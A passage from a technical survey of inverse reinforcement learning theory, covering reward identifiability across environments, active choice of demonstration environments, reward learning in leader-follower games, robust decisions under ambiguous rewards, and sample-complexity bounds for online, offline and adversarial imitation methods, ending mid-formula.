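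"Enough" was hard to verify in their version, but Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned it into a calculation in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. With |S| states there are 2|S| unknowns, and one degree of freedom always remains, for the harmless constant. The reward is therefore identifiable exactly when there are 2|S| − 1 independent equations. The open road and the diversion together give three independent equations, for staying, going and being at the beach. With two states, 2 × 2 − 1 = 3, so the pair is sufficient.

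The environments can also have the same dynamics if the demonstrators have different discount factors. With a discount factor of 0.8 and an open road, a beach lover still goes half the time, but a driver goes only 31 per cent of the time, because a more patient driver is in less of a hurry to use up the one drive. Rolland and colleagues noticed that the test for two discount factors is the same as the test for recovering a state-only reward from one demonstrator.

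Two environments are far fewer than Amin and Singh needed for an optimal agent, whose choices carry less information. This works only if the assumed choice rule is right and the reward is the same in both environments. Different people in the two environments may want different things, so Rolland and colleagues suggest following one person through an environment that changes over time, which is common in economics.

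Many problems contain an exogenous variable, such as the weather or a stock market, which evolves regardless of what the agent does. Rolland and colleagues proved that the reward in these problems can't be identified, even up to a constant, no matter how many environments the agent is observed in. For example, a person who loves sunshine and one who loves rain can't act on that difference, so their behaviour doesn't reveal a reward bonus for either kind of weather in any environment.

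### Transfer without identification

If a love of sunshine can't affect any decision, a helper can safely get it wrong. Rolland and colleagues therefore set a weaker requirement, that every reward that fits two environments also produce the right behaviour in a third. They showed that this transfer succeeds if and only if watching the demonstrator in the third environment would rule out none of those rewards. Otherwise, at least one reward that fits the first two leads to worse behaviour in the third.

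They tested this on a grid where the wind pushes the agent one square at each step. The grid has 400 states, each combining a position and a wind direction. The agent cannot affect the wind, so the inferred reward never matched the true one. Four demonstrators who faced different winds were still enough for the learner to compute the optimal policy under new winds.

Another test used an economic model of a firm that invests while its productivity fluctuates. This model also has 400 states, so identifying the reward requires 799 independent equations. Two environments supplied only 552, so the reward remained ambiguous. It still transferred from environments with productivity shocks of size 0.02 and 0.04 to one with shocks of size 0.6. When the researchers also restricted the reward to a weighted sum of sales, capital and investment, the learner recovered the weights exactly.

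These results assume that the learner knows the demonstrators' policies perfectly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), also by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, shows that the conditions no longer guarantee transfer when the policies are estimated from a finite set of demonstrations. Two environments can be almost identical and still pass the rank test. Suppose the second environment is the open road with a 1 per cent chance that a drive ends back at home. The equations are still independent, but the chance of "go" is 50 per cent under A and 50.1 per cent under B. Telling A and B apart by two standard errors takes roughly 750,000 choices, compared with 36 with the full diversion.

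Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how much the environments differ, using the angles between the sets of reward changes that each environment leaves undetected. Rolland and colleagues offer a related safeguard for dynamics known only to within an error ε. The learner computes how far its equations are from losing their independence, and relies on the rank test only if that margin exceeds ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount factor.

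### Choosing which environment to show

Some environments reveal much more about the reward than others, so a learner that can choose its environment should choose carefully. In 2024 Thomas Kleine Buening, Victor Villin and Christos Dimitrakakis proposed environment design for IRL, in which the learner looks for dynamics where its current estimate is likely to perform worst and asks for a demonstration there. In their experiments this gave more transferable rewards from fewer demonstrations than random environments did, but they had no guarantee of how many demonstrations it would take. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) provided such a guarantee.

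Their learner has a fixed list of available dynamics. In each round it picks one, watches the demonstrator perform the task under those dynamics and updates its estimate of the reward. It tries to find a reward that works well under all the dynamics on the list, and its score is the loss on the worst one. The setting suits a robotics laboratory that can easily change the weight or friction of an object but has to pay a skilled operator for every demonstration.

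**Curvature as information.** The reward is a weighted sum of known features with weights θ. The slope of the optimal smoothed value with respect to θ is the demonstrator's expected feature count. The curvature, or second derivative, is therefore how fast behaviour, as measured by these counts, changes with the weights. A few demonstrations are enough to reveal a small difference in reward where the curvature is high, but no number of demonstrations can reveal it where the curvature is zero. Zero curvature comes from potential shaping and from states the demonstrator can't reach.

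For a single choice between two actions, where one has probability p, the curvature is p(1 − p) times the square of the rate at which the reward change shifts the log-odds. Moving from reward A towards reward B on the open road doesn't shift the odds, so the information is zero. With the diversion, the log-odds rise one for one with the reward for driving, so a person who goes half the time provides 0.25 units per choice. One who goes 99 per cent of the time provides about 0.01 units, so the learner gets much more information from a close decision than from an easy one.

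**Active choice.** The learner adds up the curvature from all past rounds. For each available environment, it then finds the direction in reward space where the new information would be largest relative to what it already has. This ratio is the environment's gain. Suppose the learner has 20 units of information about how much the person likes one goal and 2 units about another. A maze that offers 1 unit on the first goal and 0.1 on the second has a gain of 0.05. A maze that offers 0.1 and 1 has a gain of 0.5, so the learner picks that one. Villin and colleagues proved that the loss in any environment on the list is at most its gain times the square of the learner's remaining uncertainty, so the environment with the largest gain is also where the current reward may fail worst.

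**Warm-up.** The curvature depends on the true reward, which the learner is still trying to estimate. The algorithm therefore begins by going through the list in turn until its estimate of the reward is close enough for the calculated curvatures to be roughly right. The warm-up length required by the proof grows with the fourth power of the number of steps in a task, and it can't be computed exactly without knowing the reward. The experiments used a third of the budget for warm-up.

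After n rounds with m demonstrations each, the loss on the worst environment is at most of order

d\* × d_U / (nm)

up to logarithmic factors, provided that the warm-up takes no more than half the rounds and m isn't too large. Here d_U is the number of independent reward directions that the list can reveal, and d\* is a related quantity that also reflects how noisy the demonstrations are. Doubling the demonstrations halves the bound. The number of environments doesn't appear. For a learner that keeps going through the list in turn, the same analysis gives d\* × |𝒫| / (nm), where |𝒫| is the length of the list. With 100 environments and 10 directions, active choice improves the guarantee about tenfold.

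For an environment that isn't on the list, the bound has another term, which doesn't shrink as n grows. This term depends on how sensitive behaviour in that environment is to reward directions that no listed environment reveals. For example, if every road on the list is open, the learner won't find out what the person would do at a diversion unless the list is improved.

Villin and colleagues tested the method by letting the learner choose among 100 random mazes, each with 49 squares and three goals of unknown value. Without a warm-up, active choice was as accurate after 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn was after 100. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60, which suggests that the warm-up was much longer than needed. The learner often picked unsolvable mazes. When walls block all the goals but leave the rest open, a soft-optimal person wanders at random, and the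 learner can infer that all the ordinary squares are worth the same.

Another experiment used random environments with 20 states and five actions. Each learner saw 100 demonstrations from a list of ten environments and then acted in 1,000 new ones. In one kind of list, all the environments differed from one another to a similar degree. In the other, some were nearly redundant and some were very different from the rest.

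| Method | Worst loss × 100, evenly varied list | Worst loss × 100, unevenly varied list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design (2024) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one fixed environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL, an imitation method, in one fixed environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |
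| Behaviour cloning in one fixed environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| RIME, an imitation method for varied dynamics | 4.91 | 24.47 |

On the evenly varied list, most of the improvement comes from variety, since going through the environments in turn works almost as well as choosing among them. Choosing matters when the list is uneven, because a learner that goes through it in order wastes demonstrations on near-duplicates.

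In the results for a single environment, copying the demonstrator's actions beat inferring a reward in both columns. This counts against the usual argument for IRL, that a reward transfers better than a copied policy. An ambiguous reward can lead the learner to pursue the wrong goal in a new environment, while a copied policy at least repeats actions that made sense in the original one.

All the demonstrators in these tests were programs that followed the soft-optimal rule at a β the learner knew. The theory extends to demonstrators who break the rule, with an added error proportional to how far they fall short. The method also needs a table of states and has to solve the decision problem separately for every environment it uses. Villin and colleagues describe a version for learners that can't interact step by step. It selects all the environments in advance, using a reward of zero as its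 first guess, so a designer could plan an offline dataset in the same way.

### The learner's own conduct as a change of dynamics

A machine that works beside a person usually can't rebuild the environment, but its own behaviour is part of the person's environment. If the kitchen robot starts cleaning every night, it changes what the person achieves by sweeping in the evening. In 2022, Buening and colleagues applied this idea to a machine and a partner with a shared reward. They showed that the machine can learn the reward efficiently if its policies have a large enough effect on the partner's situation.

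Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, extended the idea to parties with different aims. A leader commits to a policy, a soft-optimal follower responds, and the leader tries to learn the follower's reward so it can choose its own policy well. Their main example is a ranger who plans patrols against poachers.

Suppose a poacher can hunt in the north or the south. The north is worth v more to the poacher than the south, but a patrol there lowers its value by c. If the ranger patrols the north on a share μ of days, the poacher's log-odds of going north are v − μc. A ranger who always patrols half the time and sees the poacher go north half the time learns only that v = c/2. The values v = 1, c = 2 and v = 2, c = 4 fit equally well. But to bring the poacher's visits down to 27 per cent, the ranger must patrol the north every day in the first case and three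 days in four in the second. A trial period without patrols would distinguish the two cases, because the poacher would then go north 73 per cent of the time in the first and 88 per cent in the second.

Bergerault and colleagues proved that this can happen whatever fixed policy the leader uses. They constructed games in which no algorithm that observes responses to only one policy can guarantee a loss below a certain level with probability greater than 1/2, however many responses it observes. Their algorithm starts with a planned set of varied policies and then repeatedly picks the policy whose response should be most informative. Its loss after K observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, and they proved that no algorithm can improve on that rate in general.

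With a hundred times more data, this bound falls by a factor of 10, whereas Villin and colleagues' bound falls by a factor of 100. The difference comes from whose reward the learner serves. A helper that maximises nearly the right reward is close to the maximum of a smooth function, where a small error causes a loss proportional only to its square. A ranger who slightly misjudges the poacher has a loss directly proportional to the error.

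In a simulated anti-poaching task, the algorithm roughly matched or beat all the methods it was compared with, including some that could observe play at equilibrium from the start. The theory covers games with a single move per round, and the follower responds only to the current policy. Real poachers who realised the ranger was experimenting, however, could act misleadingly for a while to get lighter patrols later.

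### Acting on an ambiguous reward

When no further evidence is available, most algorithms pick one of the remaining rewards more or less arbitrarily and act as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that nothing justifies the choice and that the user gets no estimate of how badly it may turn out. Skalse and colleagues had proposed accepting the ambiguity if all the remaining rewards are equivalent for the intended use. Lazzati and Metelli point out that this condition is hard to verify and does not distinguish trivial differences from disastrous ones.

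Their alternative needs a loss function L(r, x), which says how much the user would lose by choosing x if r were the true reward. The choice x might be a policy for new dynamics, or an estimate of how much better one policy is than another. If ℛ is the feasible reward set, the learner picks

x = the choice with the smallest value of max L(r, x) over all r in ℛ

The remaining worst-case loss measures how uninformative the data are for this purpose. Data that are perfect for one use can be poor for another.

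Suppose the learner has narrowed the traveller's reward to A or B and must choose on their behalf. At the diversion, it should always drive, because driving is best under B and no worse than any other action under A. The learner doesn't need to know which reward is correct there. But suppose a tide surrounds the house, so that "stay" ends at the beach and "go" leads back home. The best action under A is then the opposite of the best action under B.

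| Policy in X | Loss if A is true | Loss if B is true | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "stay" (best under A) | 0 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| Always "go" (best under B) | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| "Go" with probability 0.8 at each step | 0.462 | 0.462 | 0.462 |

The robust policy is optimal under neither reward. Lazzati and Metelli found something similar when the learner must output a reward instead of a policy. The safest reward may lie outside the feasible set, although IRL researchers had concentrated on finding rewards inside it.

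A Bayesian learner that thought A and B equally likely would follow Ramachandran and Amir and act on the mean reward, which here means always driving. Its expected loss would be 0.347, lower than the robust policy's 0.462. Lazzati and Metelli plan for the worst case because they assume the learner has only a set of candidate rewards, with no probabilities to average over. If even the robust choice could lose more than the user can accept, they advise collecting more feedback, or settling for a weaker guarantee if no more is available.

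## From 2021: how much data online and offline learners need

The results on ambiguity assumed that the learner knew the dynamics and the demonstrator's policy exactly. In practice it has to estimate both from samples, and before 2021 theorists knew little about how errors in those estimates affect the inferred reward. Each algorithm also chose a reward by its own rule, such as the widest margin or the highest entropy, which made it hard to separate the effects of scarce data from those of the rule. *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by studying how accurately a learner can estimate the whole feasible reward set, leaving the choice of a single reward for later.

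### A formula for the whole set

Ng and Russell's inequalities test whether a given reward is feasible. Metelli and colleagues derived a formula that generates every feasible reward. Pick any number V(s) for each state, and any number G(s, a) of at least zero for each action that the demonstrator never takes in that state. Set G to zero for the actions the demonstrator does take. Then

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − G(s, a)

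is feasible, and every feasible reward has this form. V is the value function of the demonstrator's policy under that reward. G is how far an avoided action falls short of the demonstrator's choice, and −G is what reinforcement learning researchers call the action's advantage.

Suppose the person in the kitchen sweeps a dirty floor and leaves a clean one alone. The formula returns the original reward (1 for each step with a clean floor, minus 1 for sweeping) if V(clean) = 5, V(dirty) = 2.5, and the gaps are 0.5 for waiting on a dirty floor and 1 for sweeping a clean one. If V = 0 everywhere and both gaps are 1, it returns a reward of 0 for whatever the person does and −1 for anything else, which explains the behaviour just as well.

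In the formula, a wrong belief about the demonstrator matters only if the learner misjudges which actions the demonstrator takes. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in a given state, one observation in that state is enough. Errors in the estimated dynamics enter through the formula's sum. If the robot thinks the broom works 65 per cent of the time instead of 75, and keeps the same V, its estimate of the reward for sweeping is wrong by 0.8 × 0.1 × (5 − 2.5) = 0.2. The robot needs about 7,500 strokes of the broom to bring the standard error of that estimate down to 0.01, and four times as many to halve it.

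### A simulator that answers anywhere

Metelli and colleagues let their learner query a simulator with any state and action, and the simulator returned a next state and the demonstrator's choice. The learner would then use the inferred reward in a second environment whose dynamics it already knew. They had to assume that every reward feasible in the first environment was also feasible in the second, because an optimal demonstrator doesn't reveal how bad the rejected actions are.

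Their accuracy requirement compared the true and estimated sets using a pair of reference rewards, one from each. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, required more: every reward in either set must have a close counterpart in the other. They considered tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, as most later papers do, and proved that any algorithm needs on the order of

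H³SA (S + log(1/δ)) / ε²

samples in the worst case. H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions, ε the permitted error and δ the permitted probability of failure. This was the first such lower bound for estimating the feasible set. Sampling every state, action and step equally often achieves it up to logarithmic factors, so in the worst case a cleverer choice of samples can't help much.

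The extra factor S inside the brackets arises because the learner has to get all the rewards right at once. For a single reward, the learner needs only the average of one function V over the next states. Across the whole set, V can be any function, including the one that most magnifies the learner's sampling errors, so the learner has to estimate the full distribution over next states. Data from additional, imperfect demonstrators can rule out more rewards, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) shows that estimating the resulting set is statistically harder than estimating the set from a single optimal demonstrator.

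Metelli and colleagues also found a drawback in assuming that the reward depends only on the state, a common way to reduce ambiguity. Suppose a wet floor dries clean half the time if left alone, and mopping raises the chance to 51 per cent. If the reward depends only on the state, a person who mops must like clean floors at least as much as dirty ones. A learner that estimates 49 per cent instead of 51 would conclude the opposite. In their examples, an arbitrarily small error in the dynamics moves the estimated set of rewards by a fixed distance. Without the restriction, small errors in the dynamics always produce small errors in the set.

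### Exploring one episode at a time

In *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Krause and Ramponi replaced the simulator with a forward model, so their learner must act to reach a state before it can see the demonstrator's choice there.

Four paths to different objects illustrate the problem. A guide may recommend the path to a carrot over the path to a treasure. If both paths were easy, this advice would mean that the guide prefers carrots, but the guide may know that the treasure is very hard to reach. The learner has to walk the paths to interpret the advice.

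Their algorithm, AceIRL, keeps an upper bound on the error of the inferred reward for each state, action and step, which shrinks as observations accumulate. It plans a policy that leads towards large remaining errors, follows it for a batch of episodes, updates the bounds and repeats. The full version also ignores policies that are clearly not optimal and accounts for how much the next batch is likely to reduce the uncertainty. In the worst case, AceIRL needs on the order of H⁵SA/ε² samples, the same as their analysis gives for uniform sampling with a simulator, which AceIRL does not need.

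This was possible partly because they instead measured error by how well the learner would perform from the starting state, so a mistake about a hard-to-reach state counts for little. But Zhao and colleagues showed that this measure could be too loose. They constructed pairs of problems that are identical under it, although their reward sets are a distance of 1 apart under a stricter measure.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

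Neither result applied to a learner that has only a fixed dataset of past behaviour, which is the usual situation in practice. Zhao and colleagues gave the first guarantee for this case that requires only a polynomial amount of data and computing time. Their dataset contains K episodes from a behaviour policy. For each step, it also includes either the demonstrator's action in that state or only whether the demonstrator might have taken the recorded action. If the demonstrator produced the episodes, the recorded actions already provide this information.

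Their offline algorithm, Reward Learning with Pessimism, has three steps:

1. It estimates the dynamics from the frequencies in the data and notes which actions the demonstrator takes.
2. For each choice of V and G, it computes a penalty b(s, a), which is large where the data contain few examples of action a in state s.
3. It puts the estimates into the formula for feasible rewards and subtracts the penalty.

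With high probability, the penalty keeps the estimated reward r̂ at or below the corresponding true reward r everywhere. Suppose the penalty were simply 1/√n after n observations. If the estimate after four uses of a mop is 0.3 and the true reward is −0.1, subtracting the penalty of 0.5 gives −0.2, which is below the true reward. After 10,000 observations, the penalty is only 0.01.

This caution, which researchers call pessimism, matters when the learner goes on to plan. A planner looks for high rewards, so it tends to pick out accidental overestimates. Let π be the best policy under r and π̂ the best policy under r̂, and let J(π; r) be the total reward that π collects under r. If the two rewards give π nearly the same value, within ε, then

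J(π̂; r) ≥ J(π̂; r̂) ≥ J(π; r̂) ≥ J(π; r) − ε

The first step holds because r̂ is never higher than r, and the second because π̂ is the best policy under r̂. The learner therefore loses at most ε, even if r̂ is badly wrong in places that π never visits.

The amount of data this takes depends on coverage, which Zhao and colleagues measure with a coefficient C\*. The learner names an evaluation policy, the one whose value it wants to get right. If d_eval and d_data are the probabilities that the evaluation policy and the data policy reach state s at step h and take action a there, then C\* is an upper limit on

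(1/HS) Σ d_eval(s, a) / d_data(s, a)

summed over all steps, states and actions. The algorithm needs on the order of

H⁴ S C\* log N / ε²

episodes when ε is small. N is the number of value functions needed to approximate all those under consideration, and log N is at most about S, up to logarithmic factors. A further term, proportional to 1/ε, becomes large if the data record only the demonstrator's actions and the demonstrator takes some action very rarely. No offline algorithm can manage with fewer than about H²SC\* × min(S, A)/ε² episodes on every problem.

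### What exploration replaces

The online learner of Zhao and colleagues chooses its own data and then runs the same offline algorithm. It first uses reward-free exploration, a technique that Jin and colleagues introduced in 2020 to prepare an agent for any reward it might receive later:

1. The learner works forwards through the steps of an episode, estimating how often different policies would reach each state.
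2. At each step it looks for the mix of policies that maximises the sum of the logarithms of the visit probabilities. A logarithm falls steeply near zero, so neglecting any state and action that the learner could reach is expensive.
3. It runs that mix to learn the dynamics of the step and moves on to the next.
4. It then combines what it has learned into one exploratory policy and collects a dataset with it, including the demonstrator's feedback.

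The online requirement is on the order of

H⁴ S A log N / ε²

episodes, with a lower bound of about H³SA × min(S, A)/ε². The number of actions A has taken the place of C\*. A problem with one state and one step shows why. If the learner tries all A actions equally often, d_data is 1/A for each. For any evaluation policy, the ratios then add up to A times the sum of that policy's action probabilities, which is A. Reward-free exploration achieves the same total, up to a constant, in problems with many states and steps.

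The difference can be very large. Suppose a corridor has H rooms, and in each room one action leads forward and the other leads back to the first room. The evaluation policy always goes forward, but the data come from someone who chose each action by tossing a coin.

| Rooms and steps | C\* for the coin-tosser's data | Number of actions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 2 |
| 20 | 5,200 | 2 |
| 30 | 2.4 million | 2 |

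A learner that chooses actions by coin toss reaches the last of 30 rooms without a wrong turn about once in 500 million attempts. A learner that explores finds out which action leads forward and then uses it to reach the last room.

A fixed dataset isn't always worse. If a demonstrator walked the corridor and the learner only wants to evaluate the demonstrator's own policy, C\* is at most 1, which is below A. Zhao and colleagues also reduce H⁴ to H³ in this case. But the offline guarantee covers only one evaluation policy at a time, while the online guarantee covers all policies at once. C\* also becomes infinite if the evaluation policy does anything that isn't in the data.

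The online learner has a second advantage that A and C\* don't capture, which is that it receives the demonstrator's feedback in every state it visits. Estimating the dynamics takes most of the samples, because the estimates improve only gradually. Feedback from the demonstrator can take far fewer samples, but without it the learner may never find out what the demonstrator would do in an unvisited state.

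The formulas show how data requirements grow, but they aren't practical estimates of how many episodes to plan for. The online theorem applies only when ε is below H⁻⁹(SA)⁻⁶. With 10 steps, 20 states and 5 actions, that limit is 10⁻²¹, at which the leading term is about 2 × 10⁴⁹ episodes, excluding constants and logarithmic factors. The upper and lower bounds agree on how the number of episodes depends on S only when there are at least as many actions as states, which is unusual.

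### What a fixed dataset cannot settle

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, argued that the feasible set was the wrong target for an offline learner. The usual definition of this set requires the demonstrator's policy to be optimal in every state, including states the demonstrator never reaches. They first relaxed the definition to require only that the policy achieve the highest possible total reward from the start, so the learner no longer needs to know what the demonstrator would do in the unreached states.

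One difficulty remains: the data may never show where the actions that the demonstrator avoids would lead. Even with unlimited data, several models of the dynamics then fit equally well, and each gives a different feasible set. Lazzati and colleagues proved that no algorithm can learn the true set under such partial coverage. They proposed learning two other sets:

- The **inner set** contains the rewards that are feasible under every model of the dynamics that fits the data.
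- The **outer set** contains the rewards that are feasible under at least one such model.

The true set always lies between them, and they are the tightest limits possible from the data. If the data cover every action in every state, all three sets are the same.

Suppose the person in the kitchen has one chance to sweep before guests arrive. Sweeping lowers their reward by c and gives a 75 per cent chance of a clean floor, which is worth g, a positive number. If they don't sweep, the floor becomes clean anyway with probability q, so sweeping is optimal when 0.75g − c ≥ qg. We can't learn q from a video of someone who always sweeps. If q is 0, sweeping makes sense for any c up to 0.75g. If q is 1, it makes sense only if c is at most −0.25g, meaning the person enjoys sweeping. The ordinary explanation, that sweeping is a chore worth doing for a clean floor, is therefore in the outer set but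 not the inner set.

Lazzati and colleagues proved that this happens whenever the data come only from a demonstrator who always takes the same action in a given state. Every reward in the inner set then gives the demonstrator's action at least as much immediate reward as any alternative. A learner that accepts only rewards it can be sure of therefore can't represent a sacrifice now for a benefit later, and IRL becomes much like copying. When learning from the demonstrator's own episodes, with C\* at most 1, the learner needs little data to find a reward that leads it to perform about as well as the demonstrator in the same environment, but it doesn't learn why the demonstrator rejected the alternatives.

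Data from someone who behaves differently can fix the problem. If the learner knows where an alternative action leads, and it leads somewhere different, the inner set contains reward functions that give the alternative a higher immediate reward. Lazzati and colleagues therefore use two datasets, one from the demonstrator and one from a more varied behaviour policy. The first can be quite small, since it only has to include every state on the demonstrator's usual routes. If the rarest of these appears in 1 per cent of episodes, about 300 episodes are enough to see it with 95 per cent confidence. The required accuracy ε affects only the size of the second dataset.

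The first algorithm, IRLO, estimates the dynamics and computes the two sets as if the estimate were exact. With little data, it may wrongly include or exclude rewards. The second, PIRLO, considers all the dynamics within a margin of error around the estimate. It keeps a reward in the inner set only if the reward meets that set's condition under all of these dynamics, and in the outer set if it meets that set's condition under at least one.

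Suppose the learner in the kitchen has seen 20 dirty floors left alone, and all of them stayed dirty. It can then be 95 per cent confident that q is below 0.14. If g is 1 and the learner knows how well the broom works, a sweeping cost of up to 0.61 is definitely feasible and a cost above 0.75 is definitely infeasible. The learner can't yet tell whether costs in between are feasible.

Zhao and colleagues apply pessimism by lowering the numbers within each reward, whereas PIRLO shrinks the inner set and enlarges the outer one so that, with high probability, the true set stays between them. The demonstrator is then exactly optimal, not just nearly optimal, under every reward in the inner set. This guarantee requires extra data, in an amount proportional to H⁶ and inversely proportional to how often the varied dataset shows the rarest part of the demonstrator's route. Because the sets contain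 infinitely many rewards, the program takes a candidate reward and classifies it as feasible, infeasible or undecided. Lazzati and colleagues suggest using it to check the output of other IRL algorithms, and they tried it on motorway driving data with rewards that people can interpret.

The table compares the settings, omitting constants, logarithmic factors and terms that depend on δ. It replaces log N with its upper bound of about S. Z is the number of combinations of state, action and step that the data policy can reach, at most HSA.

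| Work | What the learner may do | What it must estimate accurately | Leading cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metelli and colleagues, 2021 | Query a simulator and the demonstrator anywhere | Best values under reference rewards | SA/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples |
| Metelli and colleagues, 2023 | The same | Every feasible reward in every state | H³S²A/ε² samples |
| *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Run episodes and see the demonstrator's choices along the way | Performance from the start | H⁵SA/ε² samples |
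| Zhao and colleagues, online | The same | Every policy's value under every feasible reward | H⁴S²A/ε² episodes |
| Zhao and colleagues, offline | Read a fixed dataset | One policy's value under every feasible reward | H⁴S²C\*/ε² episodes |
| Lazzati and colleagues, IRLO | Read two fixed datasets | The inner and outer sets | H³SZ/ε² episodes |

The powers of H aren't directly comparable, because the papers define error differently and some count single samples while others count whole episodes.

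### When there are too many states

Every data requirement in the table grows with the number of states, S, which rules out problems with millions of them. The usual remedy is to describe states and actions by a limited number of features, d. In a linear MDP, both the rewards and the dynamics are linear in these features, and the amount of data ordinary reinforcement learning needs depends on d instead of S. In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati and colleagues proved that estimating the feasible set in a linear MDP still takes a number of answers proportional to S, even if the demonstrator never varies and the learner can question them in any state. The features constrain the rewards and the dynamics, but the learner can't use them to infer what the demonstrator does in a state it hasn't asked about.

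They therefore replaced the yes-or-no test of feasibility with a score that measures how far the demonstrator falls short of the best possible total under a given reward. A score of zero means the reward is feasible. Kim and colleagues later used bounds on this same shortfall.

In their example, a woman values a muffin at 1, a cake at 0.99 and a bad soup at −1, so she eats the muffin. A reward that swaps the values of the muffin and the cake is almost right, but it is infeasible. It scores only 0.01, while a reward of 1 for the soup and −1 for the rest scores 2. However, a reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the soup and −1 for the cake also scores 0.01, though it is badly wrong about what she likes. The score doesn't reflect this error because she only ever eats the muffin.

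Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, explores without using a reward or the demonstrations, and it can't query the demonstrator. To score a candidate reward, it estimates the highest achievable total reward from the exploration data and the demonstrator's total from a fixed batch of demonstrations, then takes the difference. In a linear MDP, it needs on the order of H³d/ε² demonstrations and H⁵d²/ε² episodes of exploration, regardless of the number of states. Lazzati and colleagues acknowledge that linear MDPs are too restrictive for many real applications, and they didn't test the algorithm in experiments.

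For problems with a modest number of states, they proved that scoring all possible rewards requires about H³S²A/ε² episodes of exploration, and that reward-free exploration requires the same number in the worst case. If the learner has only a few candidate rewards to score, it needs fewer episodes by a factor of S, which is about as many as it needs to learn to maximise one known reward. At least for exploration, this gives a fairly precise answer to the question in the title of the paper by Zhao and colleagues, by showing that IRL is harder than learning one task but no harder than preparing for every possible task.

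### Faster rates for soft-optimal demonstrators

These bounds mostly concern optimal demonstrators and the data needed to learn the dynamics. If the learner already knows the dynamics, it is limited by the number of demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) studied this case in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, for a learner that models the demonstrator as soft-optimal with a reward that is a weighted sum of d features. Their method is closely related to maximum causal entropy IRL.

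Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measured error as the average amount by which the log-probability of the demonstrator's trajectories is lower under the learner's model than under the demonstrator's own policy. Earlier analyses of IRL showed that the learner's excess error falls at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that it falls as 1/n, so a learner needs ten times as many demonstrations to reduce the error tenfold, instead of the hundred times as many that the old bound required.

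As in the work of Villin and colleagues, the learner's overall error grows only with the square of a small error in the weights. With n demonstrations, the error in the weights shrinks as 1/√n, so the overall error shrinks as 1/n. The main technical step was to prove that the curvature of the learner's loss doesn't change too abruptly near the minimum, which makes this argument work with a finite number of demonstrations. If actions have deterministic outcomes and the model is correct, the overall error approaches d/(2n), where d is the number of features. With 10 features, that is 0.01 after 500 demonstrations and 0.001 after 5,000.

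Unlike earlier guarantees for recovering the weights, the result doesn't require the demonstrator to visit every state. If no reward in the model fits the demonstrator exactly, the learner still approaches the best available one at the fast rate, but the mismatch between that reward and the demonstrator doesn't shrink. The theorem requires some curvature in every direction of the reward, and where the curvature is slight, the fast rate applies only after many more demonstrations. Errors in the weights also count for little in directions that hardly affect behaviour, but these directions may be the ones that matter in a new environment.

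Even when the dynamics are known, IRL doesn't always need fewer demonstrations than behaviour cloning. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that behaviour cloning achieves the same d/n rate, up to constants and logarithmic factors, if d features are enough to describe the policy directly. IRL needs fewer demonstrations when the reward is simpler than the policy, as when a driver's few preferences about roads determine which way they turn at every junction.

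## What contact with the environment adds in practice

A learner that knows the road map may need fewer demonstrations to infer a driver's few preferences than to copy every turn. A robot with a camera and twenty joints has no comparable model of its environment. Since 2016, many neural-network methods have compensated by having the learner make constant trial runs in the environment. Researchers often call these methods online because of the trial runs, although the learner gets nothing more from the demonstrator.

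### Imitation by classifier

Earlier IRL algorithms typically solved a full reinforcement learning problem for each candidate reward. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) proved that if IRL may choose any reward function, with no penalty for complexity, the best policy for the inferred reward takes each action in each state exactly as often as the demonstrator does. A learner that only needs to imitate can therefore try to match those frequencies directly, without inferring a reward.

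Their algorithm, GAIL, repeats three steps:

1. The learner runs its current policy in the environment and records what happens.
2. It trains a classifier D(s, a), a neural network that estimates the probability that a given state and action came from the learner and not the demonstrator.
3. It treats log D(s, a) as a cost and adjusts its policy slightly to lower the total.

Suppose a learner brakes at a junction three times as often as the demonstrator and coasts a third as often. With equal amounts of data from both, a well-trained classifier gives a 0.75 probability that a braking action came from the learner, and 0.25 for a coasting action. The costs are the natural logs of these probabilities, −0.29 for braking and −1.39 for coasting, so the learner coasts more to lower its cost. Once all the frequencies match, the classifier gives 0.5 for every action.

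Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using demonstrations of about 50 steps each. It almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the demonstrator's performance. On a simulated humanoid it matched the demonstrator with every amount of data they tried, while behaviour cloning never got above 60 per cent. Behaviour cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, reaching with a simple arm. The demonstrator was a program trained on the true reward, and GAIL needed about as many trial runs as that training had taken.

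Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that GAIL leaves no usable reward behind, since a classifier that gives 0.5 everywhere favours nothing. Their method, AIRL, builds the reward into the classifier:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

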